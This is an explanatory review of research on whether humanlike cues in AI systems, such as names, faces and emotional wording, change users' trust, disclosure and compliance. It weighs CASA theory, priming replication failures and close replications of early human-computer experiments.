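# How strong is the evidence that humanlike cues in AI systems change trust, disclosure and compliance

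## What humanlike cues are and what they are said to do

Humanlike cues are features that make an AI system resemble a person, such as a face, a name, a voice, the word "I" or emotional wording. Designers add them to software and robots to make the machines easier to use, to keep people engaged and, often, to win their trust. Researchers in psychology and human-computer interaction study whether the cues have these effects. They call attributing human qualities to nonhuman things anthropomorphism.

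Suppose a customer tells a bank's chatbot that a card has stopped working. A plain version replies that the card expired on Friday, that a new one takes five working days, that the bank needs a delivery address, and that the customer should choose a new PIN. A humanlike version opens with "Hi, I'm Alex", adds "Oh no, that must be stressful" and a worried emoji, and then gives the same information in the first person. These additions don't make the five-day estimate more accurate or the address safer with the bank, so a customer who responds only to information should treat the two replies alike. Much writing on AI risk assumes that a customer who gets the humanlike reply will believe the estimate more readily, give the address with less hesitation and be more likely to change the PIN.

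### Kinds of cue

*A Taxonomy of Social Cues for Conversational Agents* (Feine, Gnewuch and colleagues, 2019) brought together scattered research on what makes people react socially to chatbots and voice assistants, and grouped the cues as verbal, visual, auditory or invisible. *The Artificial Personality Model* (2026) still uses these four groups. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to a Credible and Socially Present Robot* (Xu, Chen and You, 2023) sorts robot cues mainly into voice, appearance, movement and language. Most of the cues that experimenters vary in AI systems fall into five groups.

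| Group | Humanlike version | Plain version |
|---|---|---|
| Appearance | Face, human avatar, eye gaze, gesture, body shape | Robot icon or no picture |
| Voice | Natural speech, accent, "um" and "er" | Flat synthetic speech, or text only |
| Wording | "I", apologies, sympathy, emoji, small talk | Impersonal, factual sentences |
| Timing | Typing indicator, pauses, uneven reply length | Immediate replies of steady length |
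| Identity | Personal name, gender, life story | A product name or none |

Wording is the most varied group of cues. In *A Taxonomy of Linguistic Expressions That Contribute To Anthropomorphism of Language Technologies*, DeVrio, Cheng and colleagues (2025) collected 395 cases of system output from 50 sources and found 19 types of expression that can make text seem human. Some are obvious, such as "Please don't hate me" from Microsoft's Bing Chat. Others are easy to miss, such as "My apologies" at the start of a GPT-4 refusal. Designers do not choose all of these expressions. Gabriel and colleagues (2024) point out in *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* that language models learn from text full of people's first-hand accounts of their own states and experiences, so humanlike phrasing can be a by-product of training. So in experiments with modern chatbots, even the less humanlike version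 usually contains some humanlike cues.

Users notice the timing of a chatbot's replies. In *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes*, Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues (2025) had 1,100 people in ten countries chat with GPT-4o about everyday topics such as food, then asked what had made it feel human or not. About 32% mentioned the flow of the conversation and 22.5% the speed of the replies, while fewer than 0.5% mentioned consciousness.

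A humanlike cue is a feature of a system, such as a chatbot's name, and adding one may not make users perceive the system as more human. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, stress the distinction between how designers present a system and how people interpret it. Perceived humanness also has several components. Ischen, Wang and Smit (2026), in *The Right Kind of Human-Like*, used responses from 373 participants to develop separate measures of humanlike appearance, humanlike capacities (e.g., to think, feel or choose) and humanlike personality (competence, warmth, morality). A sympathetic phrase might raise perceived warmth without changing perceived competence, which matters if trust in advice depends on competence.

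### Cues, labels and content

Two other manipulations resemble a change of cues and often accompany one. The first is the label, which is what the experimenter tells people about who or what they are dealing with. In *Algorithm appreciation*, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) asked 202 participants to guess a person's weight from a photograph, then gave them all the same advice, 163 pounds. Some read that the figure came from an algorithm, and others that it was the average guess of earlier participants. Both descriptions were true, because the algorithm only averaged those guesses. Any difference between the groups is therefore an effect of the label and isn't evidence about the effect of an emoji or a friendly voice. Researchers in this field have long used this method. In *Source orientation in human-computer interaction*, Sundar and Nass (2000) gave all participants an identical session at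 a computer, but told some that they were dealing with the computer and others that they were dealing with its programmers.

The other manipulation changes what the system says. For a second experiment, with 2,400 people in six countries, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues built chatbots that differed along two dimensions. On the first, the humanlike version had a name (Alex, or a local equivalent), a human emoji as its picture, a casual tone and an uneven response speed, while the other version had a robot emoji and gave quick, neutral replies. On the second, the humanlike version showed warmth and empathy, asked social follow-up questions and adapted to the user's style, while the other was factual and task-oriented. All participants knew they were talking to an AI, so the label stayed constant, but the content varied because a chatbot that asks follow-up questions holds a different conversation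 from one that does not. Users wrote more to the most humanlike version, which Schimmelpfennig and colleagues attributed to its own longer messages.

With some wording, the humanlike cue and the content are hard to separate even in principle. "Maybe" and "I'm not sure" make a system seem aware of its limits, and DeVrio and colleagues count such phrases among the humanlike expressions. But these phrases also carry information, since a sensible user should rely less on a hedged answer. Many studies mix cue, label and content in one treatment, so their results reflect the combination.

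### What counts as trust, disclosure and compliance

The simplest way to measure trust is to ask people about it. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues asked participants "How much do you trust the AI system?", with answers ranging from no trust at all to complete trust, and whether the information it gave was correct. Such answers measure self-reported trust. Participants risk nothing by answering, so someone who has just had a pleasant chat may give a high rating without being willing to rely on the system when something is at stake.

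To measure trust through behaviour, a study has to give participants something to lose. In the trust game, which economists devised for pairs of people, one player receives money and may send some of it to a partner. The experimenter multiplies the amount sent, and the partner decides how much to return. In the version that Schimmelpfennig and colleagues used, the participant starts with 100 points, each worth 2.5 US cents, and sends *x* of them to the AI. The AI receives 3*x* and returns *y*, which can be anywhere from 0 to 3*x*, so the participant ends with 100 − *x* + *y*. Someone who sends 40 points and gets 60 back finishes with 120 points, or $3.00. If the AI returns nothing, they finish with 60. The amount sent is the measure of trust. It also reflects willingness to gamble, but random assignment should balance that between the participants who get the plain chatbot and those who get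 the humanlike one.

Weight of advice is the other common behavioural measure. The participant makes an estimate, sees the advice and estimates again:

weight of advice = (second estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

A person who guesses 143 pounds, sees advice of 163 and settles on 153 has moved halfway to the advice, which gives a weight of 0.5. A weight of 0 means that the person ignored the advice, and 1 means full adoption. According to Logg and colleagues, people typically move only 30 to 35% of the way towards another person's advice, although splitting the difference would usually make them more accurate. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) notes that the weight can fall below 0 or exceed 1 and becomes unstable when the advice is close to the first guess. For example, someone who moves from 162 to 165 after advice of 163 has a weight of 3. Logg and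 colleagues reset values outside the range to 0 or 1.

Disclosure is the personal information that people reveal. Researchers can count what participants tell a chatbot or ask what they would be willing to tell it, and the two measures are easily confused. Sundar and Kim (2019), in *Machine Heuristic*, had 160 people book a flight through a chat agent that asked for their credit card details. According to the abstract, users were more likely to reveal the details to a machine agent than to a human one. But the measure was participants' own report of whether they intended to provide the details, according to Penn State's *People more likely to trust machines than humans with their private information*.

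Compliance means doing what the system asks or recommends. Xu and colleagues describe experiments in which researchers recorded whether people donated money while a robot looked at them, and whether they left a robot switched on after it objected to being switched off. Taking advice counts as both compliance and behavioural trust, since a person who adopts a recommendation both follows it and relies on it.

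### Why cues might matter, and why they might not

The main reason to expect an effect is social-actor theory, often called CASA ("computers are social actors"), which Clifford Nass and Byron Reeves developed in the 1990s. Their book *The Media Equation* makes the strongest version of the claim, that people treat computers and television as they treat real people and places. Reeves and Nass argue that human brains evolved in a world where anything that talked was a person, and have not had time to adapt to machines that talk. *Machines and Mindlessness* (Nass and Moon, 2000) argues that people apply social rules to computers "mindlessly", without considering whether the rules fit. *The User-In-Context Framework* (2026) stresses that users in the founding experiments applied these rules while denying that a computer deserved such treatment. If that is right, a cue could change behaviour without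 changing perceived humanness. The customer might tell a researcher that Alex is obviously a program and still feel that it would be rude to withhold the address.

The original theory left open which cues should matter most. Lombard and Xu (2021), in *Social Responses to Media Technologies in the 21st Century*, wrote that it lacked explicit propositions for researchers to test, and they offered a ranking of cues. They classed the face, eye gaze, gesture, a human-sounding voice and a humanlike or animal-like shape as primary cues, each enough to evoke a social response. They classed wording, size, most motion and machine-sounding speech as secondary cues, which may or may not evoke one. By this ranking, a text chatbot's cues are mostly secondary. The founding experiments used brief sessions with computers that followed fixed rules, so it is uncertain how far the theory applies to systems that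 remember and adapt to their users.

The rival expectation is that people treat a machine as a tool and judge it by whether it works, as they would a calculator, so a human name should make no difference. A stronger version holds that people sometimes trust a machine *because* it is a machine. Sundar and Kim call this the machine heuristic, a rule of thumb that machines are more secure and trustworthy than humans because they do not gossip or try to steal credit card details. In their flight-booking study, participants who held this belief strongly favoured the machine agent, while the type of agent made no difference to those who did not hold it. Penn State reported Sundar's conclusion that identifying a system as fully automated could increase trust, which is nearly the opposite of giving it a human name such as Alex. Logg and colleagues likewise found that people gave more weight to advice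 when it was labelled as coming from an algorithm, although active researchers asked to forecast one of these experiments predicted the reverse.

Each of the two expectations may hold for some outcomes. For example, a customer could enjoy talking to Alex but still prefer to type a card number into a system that has no name.

### The risk arguments

Four arguments about AI risk depend on humanlike cues. The first is that a human name or a friendly voice leads users to overestimate a system's knowledge, so they trust and follow wrong answers, perhaps in a medical emergency. The second is that users who feel they are confiding in someone reveal sensitive facts without understanding who can read them. The third is that whoever controls the system uses users' trust to steer what they buy, believe or do. The fourth is that users come to depend on a system for comfort and neglect other people. Freire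 and colleagues cite a user who told the model "This is our last day together" during OpenAI's early testing of a voice mode.

These arguments have reached corporate policy. *Unmitigated?* (2026), a study of how the world's largest companies respond to AI risks, combines them in a single definition, in which users anthropomorphise, trust or rely on a system and malicious actors may exploit that trust to harvest personal information or manipulate users. It quotes a policy from the software company SAP that AI systems must not encourage users' affection or empathy. Freire and colleagues list twenty-one such concerns. Most of them share a causal chain in which a cue makes the system seem human, this leads users to trust it, and trust leads them to disclose information or comply.

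### Measuring the size of an effect

The strength of the chain depends on how large each effect is and how certain researchers are of it. The standardised difference, written *d*, is the gap between two group means divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individuals spread around their mean. In the weight-guessing experiment, the average weight of advice was 0.45 under the algorithm label and 0.30 under the human one. The standard deviation was about 0.36, so *d* was 0.42. By convention, a *d* of 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. If scores followed a bell curve, a *d* of 0.42 would mean that a random member of the higher group would score above a random member of the lower group about 62% of the time, compared with 50% if the groups did not differ.

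Surveys usually report a correlation, *r*, which runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely two variables move together. For two groups of equal size, *r* converts to *d* by the formula *d* = 2*r* / √(1 − *r*²), so a *d* of 0.42 corresponds to an *r* of about 0.21. A correlation between perceived humanness and trust does not show that cues cause trust, because people who like a system may rate it highly on both.

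A 95% confidence interval gives the range of values that fit the data reasonably well. If researchers repeated a study many times, 95% of these intervals would contain the true value. In *Humans rely more on algorithms than social influence*, Bogert, Schecter and Watson (2021) ran three experiments in which a total of 1,500 people guessed the number of people in photographs of crowds. In the first, the algorithm label raised the weight of advice by an estimated 0.108, with an interval from 0.058 to 0.158. In the third, the estimated increase was 0.059, with an interval from 0.0004 to 0.118, which barely excludes zero.

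Statistical power is the chance that a study detects an effect of a given size if the effect exists. Researchers usually aim for 80%, which takes about 64 people in each of two groups for a *d* of 0.5 and nearly 400 in each for a *d* of 0.2. Small studies fail to detect most small effects and overestimate the ones they do detect. With 20 people per group, a difference is statistically significant at the usual threshold only if the observed *d* is above roughly 0.64, whatever the true value is.

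Preregistration means publicly committing to the hypotheses, sample size and analysis before seeing the data, so that researchers cannot later pick the analysis that gives the most favorable result. Logg and colleagues preregistered all their main experiments except the weight-guessing one, which they ran before adopting the practice. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues wrote a plan for their second experiment and followed it, but did not formally register it in advance because of an upload problem.

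A close replication repeats a study while changing its procedure as little as possible. *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers* reports that a close replication of the founding experiment on politeness to computers found no effect. Social-actor theory and social priming research share the idea that a slight cue can change people's behaviour without their noticing, and close replications overturned many well-known results in priming research.

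## What failed in priming research and how far published effects shrink

Priming means exposing people to a stimulus, usually a word or a picture, to see how it affects their response to something else. In the simplest case, people who have just read "doctor" recognise "nurse" as a word slightly faster than people who have read something unrelated. Hundreds of laboratories have reproduced effects of this kind (Pashler, Coburn and Harris, 2012, *Priming of Social Distance?*). Social priming is the much bolder claim that brief exposure to a cue changes later judgements and actions, such as how fast people walk or how much they donate, without their noticing its influence.

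### The elderly-words study

Bargh, Chen and Burrows (1996), in *Automaticity of Social Behavior*, gave 30 students at New York University what they described as a test of language ability. Each student got 30 sets of five jumbled words and had to make a sentence from four words in each set. In one version, many sets contained a word associated with old age, such as "Florida", "bingo", "wrinkle" or "retired", but none contained a word that referred to slowness. The experimenter then told the students that the elevator was down the hall, and an accomplice with a hidden stopwatch timed them as they walked the first 9.75 metres.

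Students who had read the old-age words took 8.28 seconds on average, and the others took 7.30. A second sample of 30 students gave almost the same result, 8.20 seconds against 7.23. Bargh and colleagues questioned 19 further students straight after the word task, and only one showed any awareness of a connection with old age. Replication Index's *Elderly Priming* (2026), a re-analysis of the research that followed, puts the two effects at *d* = 1.04 and 0.79, which are very large for a short word task.

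In *Behavioral Priming* (2012), Doyen, Klein and colleagues repeated the experiment in Brussels with 120 students, twice the original total, and used hidden infrared sensors instead of a stopwatch. Students who read the old-age words took 6.27 seconds and the others took 6.39. The difference was not reliable, and it was in the opposite direction from the original effect.

Doyen and colleagues then recruited ten people to act as experimenters and test 50 more students. They told half of these experimenters that the old-age words would make students walk more slowly and the other half that the words would make them walk faster, and they made it obvious which version of the task each student had. When experimenters expected slower walking, the sensors recorded 6.95 seconds for students who had read the old-age words and 6.52 for the rest. When experimenters expected faster walking, the sensors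 showed no real difference (6.07 and 6.01 seconds). But when the same experimenters timed the students by hand, they recorded 5.80 seconds for those who had read the old-age words and 6.43 for the rest, as they had expected.

An experimenter's expectations can therefore produce a priming effect, both by changing how participants behave and by distorting the measurement. It is less certain that this happened in 1996. Bargh and colleagues wrote that their experimenter packed the tasks in advance and picked them at random, so as not to know which version each student received. Bargh repeated this in a reply to the Brussels study. He also argued that the Brussels study had used too many old-age words, which could make students conscious of the theme, and that Belgians might not associate age with slowness. Replication Index answers that Doyen and colleagues had surveyed 80 people to find words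 that suited their population, while Bargh and colleagues never checked whether their own participants associated age with slowness.

Researchers had failed to reproduce the effect before the Brussels study. According to Replication Index, Dijksterhuis and colleagues ran the same comparison in 1998 and found effects of only 0.25 and 0.29, neither statistically significant. They published the experiments as evidence of a contrast effect that appeared when participants also judged a particular elderly person. Other teams reported that priming worked only in self-conscious people or under some other condition. Readers saw a growing list of successes, although several of these studies had failed to reproduce the basic difference between the two groups.

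Replication Index pooled the 15 tests available by 2012, corrected for missing null results and got a *d* of 0.42, with an interval from −0.01 to 0.71. If 0.42 were the true effect, a study of 30 people would have had about a 20% chance of finding it, and two such studies would both have succeeded about 4% of the time. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who had promoted priming in a bestselling book, urged Bargh and other leading researchers to run large joint replications, but they never did.

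### Seventy close replications

In *Evaluating the Replicability of Social Priming Studies*, Mac Giolla, Karlsson and colleagues (2024) searched widely for close replications and analysed 70 attempts to repeat 49 published findings. The original studies had 63 participants on average, and the replications had 434. The effect was smaller in the replication than in the original in 66 of the 70 cases (94%). The average effect size (*d*) fell from 0.72 to 0.14, and only 12 replications (17%) gave a significant result in the original direction.

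All 12 successful replications came from teams that included an author of the original study. Such teams made 18 attempts, with a pooled *d* of 0.40. Independent teams made 52 attempts, and none succeeded. Their pooled *d* was 0.002, with an interval from −0.03 to 0.03, all of it well below the conventional threshold for a "small" effect.

The independent replications also had an *I*² of practically zero. *I*² measures heterogeneity, the variation in results beyond chance, as a share of the total variation. Defenders of priming often argue that it depends on context, so a failed replication only reveals a condition under which the effect doesn't appear. But if priming worked in some laboratories and not in others, the results should have varied by more than chance.

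Original authors may have done so much better because they know how to run a delicate procedure, but more than 160 researchers took part in the independent attempts, and Mac Giolla and colleagues doubt that all of them lacked the skill. Alternatively, researchers with a stake in the result may make favourable choices when they analyse and report it. Only one of the 27 preregistered replications succeeded, compared with 11 of the 43 others. This difference fits the second explanation but doesn't prove it, because it was no longer significant once Mac Giolla and colleagues allowed for repeated tests of the same finding.

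The independent teams covered only 35 of the published findings and may have picked ones they already doubted, so the zero out of 52 could exaggerate the weakness of priming research as a whole. In 2023 Dai and colleagues combined a far larger set of priming studies, applied several corrections for bias and concluded that the effect is real. But according to Replication Index, the preregistered studies in that set averaged a *d* of just 0.02.

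### How a pooled estimate can be wrong

Dai and colleagues' study was a meta-analysis, which combines the results of many studies into one estimate. Averaging cancels out random errors but not errors that the studies share. Journals publish positive results more readily than null ones (publication bias), so the average of the published studies will usually be too high. Adding more studies of the same kind narrows the confidence interval without removing this bias.

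Published effect sizes can be far off, as research on hostility shows. In 1979 Srull and Wyer had people unscramble sentences, many of them describing hostile acts, and then read about a man who behaved ambiguously. Those who had unscrambled more hostile sentences judged him more hostile, by about 3 points on a scale from 0 to 10. Many similar studies followed. In 2004 DeCoster and Claypool pooled research on how priming affects judgements of other people and found a *d* of 0.35, with a narrow interval of 0.30 to 0.41.

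Then 26 laboratories jointly repeated the 1979 procedure, and the difference was 0.07 points. One of the original researchers had warned beforehand that the setting, lecture halls with at least 50 participants, might affect the result. McCarthy, Gervais and colleagues therefore organised a further test in 29 laboratories, reported in *A Multi-Site Collaborative Study of the Hostile Priming Effect* (2021). Nearly all of these laboratories tested participants in person under quieter conditions. The effect was *d* = 0.09 (interval −0.04 to 0.22) in a close replication with 2,123 people. It was *d* = 0.05 (−0.04 to 0.15) in a second version with 2,579 people, for which each laboratory wrote and tested sentences suited to its own participants. Both intervals lie entirely below the 2004 interval.

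Inattention is unlikely to explain the result, because McCarthy and colleagues excluded people who failed an attention check and found expected differences in the remaining data. For example, men reported being about 8 centimetres taller than women, and people who called reading a hobby reported reading more books. However, the study excluded about a third of participants, and more of those who had read hostile sentences (38% in the close replication) than of the others (30%), so the two groups may no longer have been fully comparable. An effect of around 0.1 also remains possible, although a typical laboratory could not detect it.

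### Watching eyes

The priming claim most relevant to a face on a screen is that pictures of eyes make people behave better. *No evidence that a range of artificial monitoring cues influence online donations* (2016) gives the usual reasoning. People care about their reputations, so they may have evolved a mechanism that reacts to any sign of being watched, even a photograph. Reeves and Nass make a similar argument about machines that talk. In one economic game, three dots arranged like a face reportedly made people more generous.

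The most famous study took place in a university coffee room where people paid by putting money in an honesty box. Melissa Bateson, Daniel Nettle and colleagues put pictures of either eyes or flowers on the wall nearby. Nettle writes in *Breaking cover on the watching eyes effect* that contributions were substantially higher with the eyes. Other field experiments had similar results. In *Images of Eyes Enhance Investments in a Real-Life Public Good* (2012), people spent about twice as long clearing garbage when images of eyes were displayed.

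Most laboratory studies used the dictator game, in which one person receives money and decides how much, if any, to give to someone else. Nettle et al. (2013) pooled seven of them, with 887 participants. Images of eyes did not reliably raise the average gift, but they made people more likely to give something, with an odds ratio of 1.39. If half of all players give something without the images, that ratio means about 58% give something with them.

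Stefanie Northover and three colleagues tested this result in two meta-analyses of generosity, and neither found a significant effect. One covered the amount given, in 26 experiments with 2,732 participants, and the other covered whether people gave anything, in 27 experiments with 19,512. Northover described both in an article for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology. Fradera (2016) gives the effect sizes as 0.03 and 0.13 in *Two meta-analyses find no evidence that "Big Brother" eyes boost generosity*.

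Northover also noted that the supposed conditions for the effect often changed from study to study. Different studies found that eyes worked only on men, only on people who were not angry, or only if they appeared briefly. One study found that they worked when few other people were around, and another when many were. Researchers had rarely replicated any of these conditions, and the two meta-analyses did not test them, so one or more may be real. But the pattern resembles that in the elderly-words studies, where researchers treated failures to find the main effect as discoveries about when it occurs.

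Online experiments come closest to a chatbot with a face, because the eyes appear on the participant's own screen. Raihani and Bshary (2012), in *A positive effect of flowers rather than eye images*, ran a dictator game on Amazon's online labour market. Players who saw eyes gave no more than players who saw a control image, and less than players who saw flowers. *No evidence that a range of artificial monitoring cues influence online donations* tested several kinds of cue on the same platform and found no effect on gifts to charity. A later replication attempt, *No effect of 'watching eyes'* (2021), also found no effect.

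For antisocial behaviour, by contrast, a meta-analysis of 15 experiments with 2,035 participants found that images of eyes cut the risk by 35%. The rationale was that people are especially sensitive to threats, so feeling watched should deter wrongdoing more consistently than it encourages generosity. Reviews of security cameras found that they reduce crime by 16%. The outcomes differ, but an apparent effect twice as large from images of eyes calls for some caution. The experiments averaged only about 136 participants, and publication bias could have inflated this estimate, as it probably did the one for hostility.

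Nettle objects when authors cite the coffee-room study as a finding that failed to replicate. Customers in the coffee room did not know they were in an experiment, few people were around to see them, and many would not otherwise have paid. Players in a laboratory game know that an experimenter is watching, and most are already fairly generous, so a picture of eyes can add little. Northover's meta-analyses covered only laboratory-type studies, and Nettle knew of no direct replication of the coffee-room study, successful or not. Similar field studies, including one on charitable donations in a Japanese tavern, had found positive effects.

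Nettle is right about what the generosity studies tested, but that defence is weak evidence for the effect. A finding that nobody has tried to repeat is unconfirmed, and field studies with null results may have gone unpublished. The distinction between settings also matters for AI. A volunteer who chats with a bot for a researcher knows that someone will read the conversation, whereas a customer at home may feel unobserved, so the two might react differently to a humanlike cue.

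### Why small studies exaggerate

Publication bias distorts results most when studies are small. With *n* people in each of two groups, the observed *d* varies by chance around its true value with a standard deviation of about √(2/*n*), which is 0.2 for 50 people per group. A result is significant at the usual threshold only if the observed *d* is at least about twice this standard deviation, or roughly 0.40.

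Suppose the true effect is *d* = 0.2. A study with 50 people per group can detect it only when chance raises the estimate to 0.40 or more, so every significant result in the right direction is at least about double the true effect. This happens in around 17% of such studies. The other 83% appear to have failed, and many are never published. The table shows how the problem changes with sample size for the same true effect.

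| People per group | Smallest significant *d* | Chance of detecting the effect | Average *d* when detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0.75 | 8% | 0.9 |
| 50 | 0.40 | 17% | 0.5 |
| 100 | 0.28 | 29% | 0.4 |
| 393 | 0.14 | 80% | 0.2 |

The elderly-words experiments had about 15 people per group. With groups that small, a true effect of *d* = 0.2 would reach significance only when it was greatly overestimated, and the second experiment's *d* of 0.79 was barely significant. With 393 people per group, a significant result would overestimate the same effect only slightly.

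Even if every researcher reports their experiment accurately, the published record will be wrong if only significant experiments appear in it. Flexible analysis makes the error worse. Preregistration guards against flexible analysis, but it does not make a small study precise, so a preregistered experiment with 50 people per group can still badly overestimate a small effect.

### How much published effects shrink in general

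Social priming is an extreme case. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026) gives a broader estimate, based on attempts to replicate 274 positive claims from 164 papers. The papers appeared in 54 journals between 2009 and 2018, in fields including economics, education and psychology. The replications were large enough to have a median power of 99.6% to detect an effect of the original size, and other researchers reviewed the replication plans in advance.

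About half of the papers (49%) replicated, meaning that the new result was significant and showed the same pattern. The median correlation fell from 0.25 in the original studies to 0.10 in the replications. These correspond to standardised differences of about 0.52 and 0.20, a medium effect and a small one. Researchers who base a new study's sample size on the published figure would therefore recruit far too few people to detect the typical effect in the replications.

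Some of this shrinkage is unavoidable because the project selected only positive results, and any such set will include some that were due to chance. Replications can also differ from the originals in ways that matter. The success rate ranged from 29% to 75% across thirteen measures of success.

Results varied considerably around the median. In about a fifth of the papers, the replication found an effect at least as large as the original. Larger original effects tended to have larger replication effects, with a rank correlation of 0.43, so the published size is somewhat informative. In the social priming replications, that correlation was only 0.10. The fall in effect size from 0.25 to 0.10 is a reasonable starting point for a rough discount on a published effect that nobody has repeated, but some effects will replicate at full size and others will disappear.

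### Whether humanlike cues are primes

Research on cues such as a chatbot's name or a robot's face resembles priming research. The cues are slight, the theory says that people respond to them without thinking, and many of the experiments used small samples. Statistical exaggeration doesn't depend on the topic, so a study of avatars with 50 people per group has the same problem described above.

Pashler and colleagues argue that social priming effects are suspiciously large given how they are supposed to arise. They listed seven well-known effects, with *d* values from 0.44 to 1.06, and compared them with a careful experiment on word priming, in which reading one word speeds up recognition of a related one. Measured the same way, word priming had a *d* of only 0.06. Social priming should need everything that word priming needs, plus further steps. The old-age words must bring old people to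 mind, that thought must bring up slowness, and the idea of slowness must then change how the person walks. Other influences can interfere at each step, so the effect ought to weaken along the way.

Pashler and colleagues also tested one of the seven effects. Williams and Bargh had reported in 2008 that people who plotted two distant points on graph paper felt less close to their families than people who plotted two nearby points. Pashler and colleagues ran the procedure with 92 students and kept the experimenter from knowing which points each student had plotted. After exclusions, average closeness on a seven-point scale was 5.36 for distant points and 5.39 for nearby ones.

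The argument about steps also applies to the chain from cue to perceived humanness, trust and disclosure. In an invented example, a name and a face raise perceived humanness by 0.5 standard deviations, each standard deviation of perceived humanness raises trust by 0.3, and each standard deviation of trust raises disclosure by 0.3. If the cues act only through this chain, trust rises by 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15 and disclosure by 0.15 × 0.3 = 0.045. An experiment would need nearly 8,000 people per group to detect the effect on disclosure reliably. Therefore, if a small study reports a *d* of 0.5 for disclosure, either chance inflated the result or the humanlike version affected disclosure more directly, for example by also asking more questions.

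The differences between cues and primes are just as important. Visibility is the most obvious difference, but it matters less than it seems because participants could see the old-age words too. Bargh and colleagues held that the important factor is whether people are aware that a prime might *influence* them. They noted that in earlier research, people who were aware of this showed the opposite effect. A user who realises that a sympathetic tone is a sales technique might likewise trust the system less.

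Priming words and chatbot cues differ more clearly in timing. In the elderly-words study, the students had finished the word puzzle before they walked down the corridor, so the effect had to last into a different task. A chatbot's name and manner are present throughout the conversation, including when it asks for an address. They are also features of what the user is judging, whereas a word puzzle has no bearing on how fast anyone should walk.

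Humanlike cues can also carry information. A reply that mentions a customer's frustration shows that the system has registered the complaint, and a well-made avatar suggests that the company has spent money on its service. Someone who trusts the system more for these reasons is drawing an inference, perhaps a mistaken one, and the failed priming studies give no reason to doubt that people draw inferences. Those failures are a good reason to distrust small studies of humanlike cues, but they are weak evidence that the true effects are zero.

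There is some evidence that social effects replicate better when participants deal with another person. *Multi-Site Replications in Social Psychology* (Baumeister, Bushman and Tice, 2023) reviewed 36 projects in which several laboratories repeated the same social psychology experiment. Four succeeded and 27 failed completely. Most of the full and partial successes involved live social interaction, but none of the complete failures did. An experimenter who stayed and interacted with the participant counted as live interaction. The only project in which participants talked freely with each other was also the only one to match the original effect size.

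Baumeister and colleagues take this as a sign that many replications bore their participants. People who sit alone and rate things on a screen may pay little attention, and researchers on several projects had to discard 20 to 40% of their data or found that their manipulation had not worked. If an experiment fails to make people sad, it cannot show whether sadness affects performance. But the three psychologists are defending a field that includes their own work, and they compared a handful of successes with many failures after the fact. Experiments with live interaction may differ from the others in many ways. Even by their count, only one of 17 multi-laboratory tests of priming succeeded, and they suspect that one had a confound.

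In research on AI, the same objection about failed manipulations would apply to an experiment in which a human name did not make the chatbot seem more human. Such an experiment would provide little evidence about whether perceived humanness affects trust, but it would help show whether the name itself poses a risk. The finding on live interaction is harder to apply to AI. A conversation with a chatbot is more engaging than a rating task, which is a reason to give more weight to experiments in which people use the system than to those in which they look at a screenshot. But in these replications, the interaction associated with success was with people, and whether a humanlike machine has the same effect is disputed.

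## Whether the early experiments on people and machines hold up when repeated

Many claims about how people respond to machines go back to a few experiments that predate modern chatbots. The four that matter most for arguments about trust and compliance involve a computer that asks how well it performed, a driverless car with a name and a voice, advisers that start to make mistakes, and a robot that begs to stay switched on. Only the oldest, the computer experiment on politeness, appears to have been closely replicated.

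### Politeness to a computer

People soften their criticism when the person they are judging asks for their opinion. Reeves and Nass (1996) gave the example of a reader who would politely tell them on the phone that their book was fine, but might be less positive if someone else called. They argued that people are polite to computers in the same way.

Nass, Moon and Carney (1999) describe the experiment behind this claim in *Are People Polite to Computers?*. Thirty Stanford undergraduates each used a desktop computer that taught them 20 facts about American culture and then gave them a 12-question test. The computer told every student that eight answers were right and praised its own teaching. The students then rated the session on qualities such as "helpful", "fair" and "friendly", ten on the same computer, ten on an identical computer in the next room, and ten on paper.

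Students who answered on the same computer gave an average score of 5.6, compared with 4.5 for those who moved to the other one (*d* of about 1.6, 95% interval roughly 0.5 to 2.6). The same-computer group's answers also varied less, as Nass and colleagues had predicted because they expected white lies to be more alike than honest opinions. The computer had no face or voice and called itself "this computer", never "I", so the result suggested that people need very little prompting to treat a machine socially.

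But with ten people per group, a difference is significant only if the observed *d* is above about 0.94. If the true effect were 0.5, fewer than one in five such experiments would detect it. Nass and colleagues reported two experiments and both succeeded, so either the true effect was very large or, as with the elderly-words studies, the published experiments succeeded more often than experiments this small should.

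### The close replication

Evelien Heyselaar repeated the experiment in 2022 at Radboud University in the Netherlands and reported the results in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*. Heyselaar used the original scripts, facts and questions on a modern desktop computer and left out the paper version. Of the 132 participants, 74 rated the session on the same computer and 58 on a different one.

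Both groups gave an average score of 5.7, and *d* was −0.03. Their answers also varied about equally. With groups of this size, the 95% interval runs from about −0.37 to 0.31, which excludes the original estimate and even a medium effect, but not a small one. Heyselaar chose the sample size to detect a *d* of 0.5 and does not mention a preregistration.

The score of 5.7 is almost the same as that of the *polite* group in the original experiment. Heyselaar suggests this may be because people now assume computers are connected. If participants thought the first computer could access their answers on the second, they may have been polite on both. The wiki article *Computers are social actors* cites a related 2011 finding by Hong and Sundar that people using cloud services judge the company providing the service instead of the machine in front of them. The experiment would then no longer measure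 politeness to a computer. However, Heyselaar didn't measure what participants assumed, and Dutch students in 2022 may simply have liked the lesson more than Stanford students did in the 1990s.

Several other teams have tested the same idea with different machines. Hoffmann, Krämer and colleagues (2009) used Max, a life-sized animated character, in *Media Equation Revisited*. Karr-Wisniewski and Prietula used computers and websites, Carolus and colleagues used smartphones, and a team at the Bundeswehr University Munich used Pepper, a humanoid robot that gestures as it talks.

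| Machine | People | Ratings when the machine asked about itself |
|---|---|---|
| Desktop computer, 1990s | 30 | Higher than on another computer, *d* about 1.6 |
| Animated character | 63 | Higher for competence, *d* = 0.66 against a questionnaire in the same room; no other significant difference on four scales |
| Computers and websites | 72 | No significant difference between computers |
| Smartphone | 108 | Almost the same as on another phone; higher than on the participant's own phone, *d* = 0.57 |
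| Pepper robot | 107 | Likability *d* = 0.41 against another robot (interval −0.07 to 0.88) and −0.06 against a tablet (−0.54 to 0.41) |
| Desktop computer, 2022 | 132 | Same as on another computer, *d* = −0.03 |

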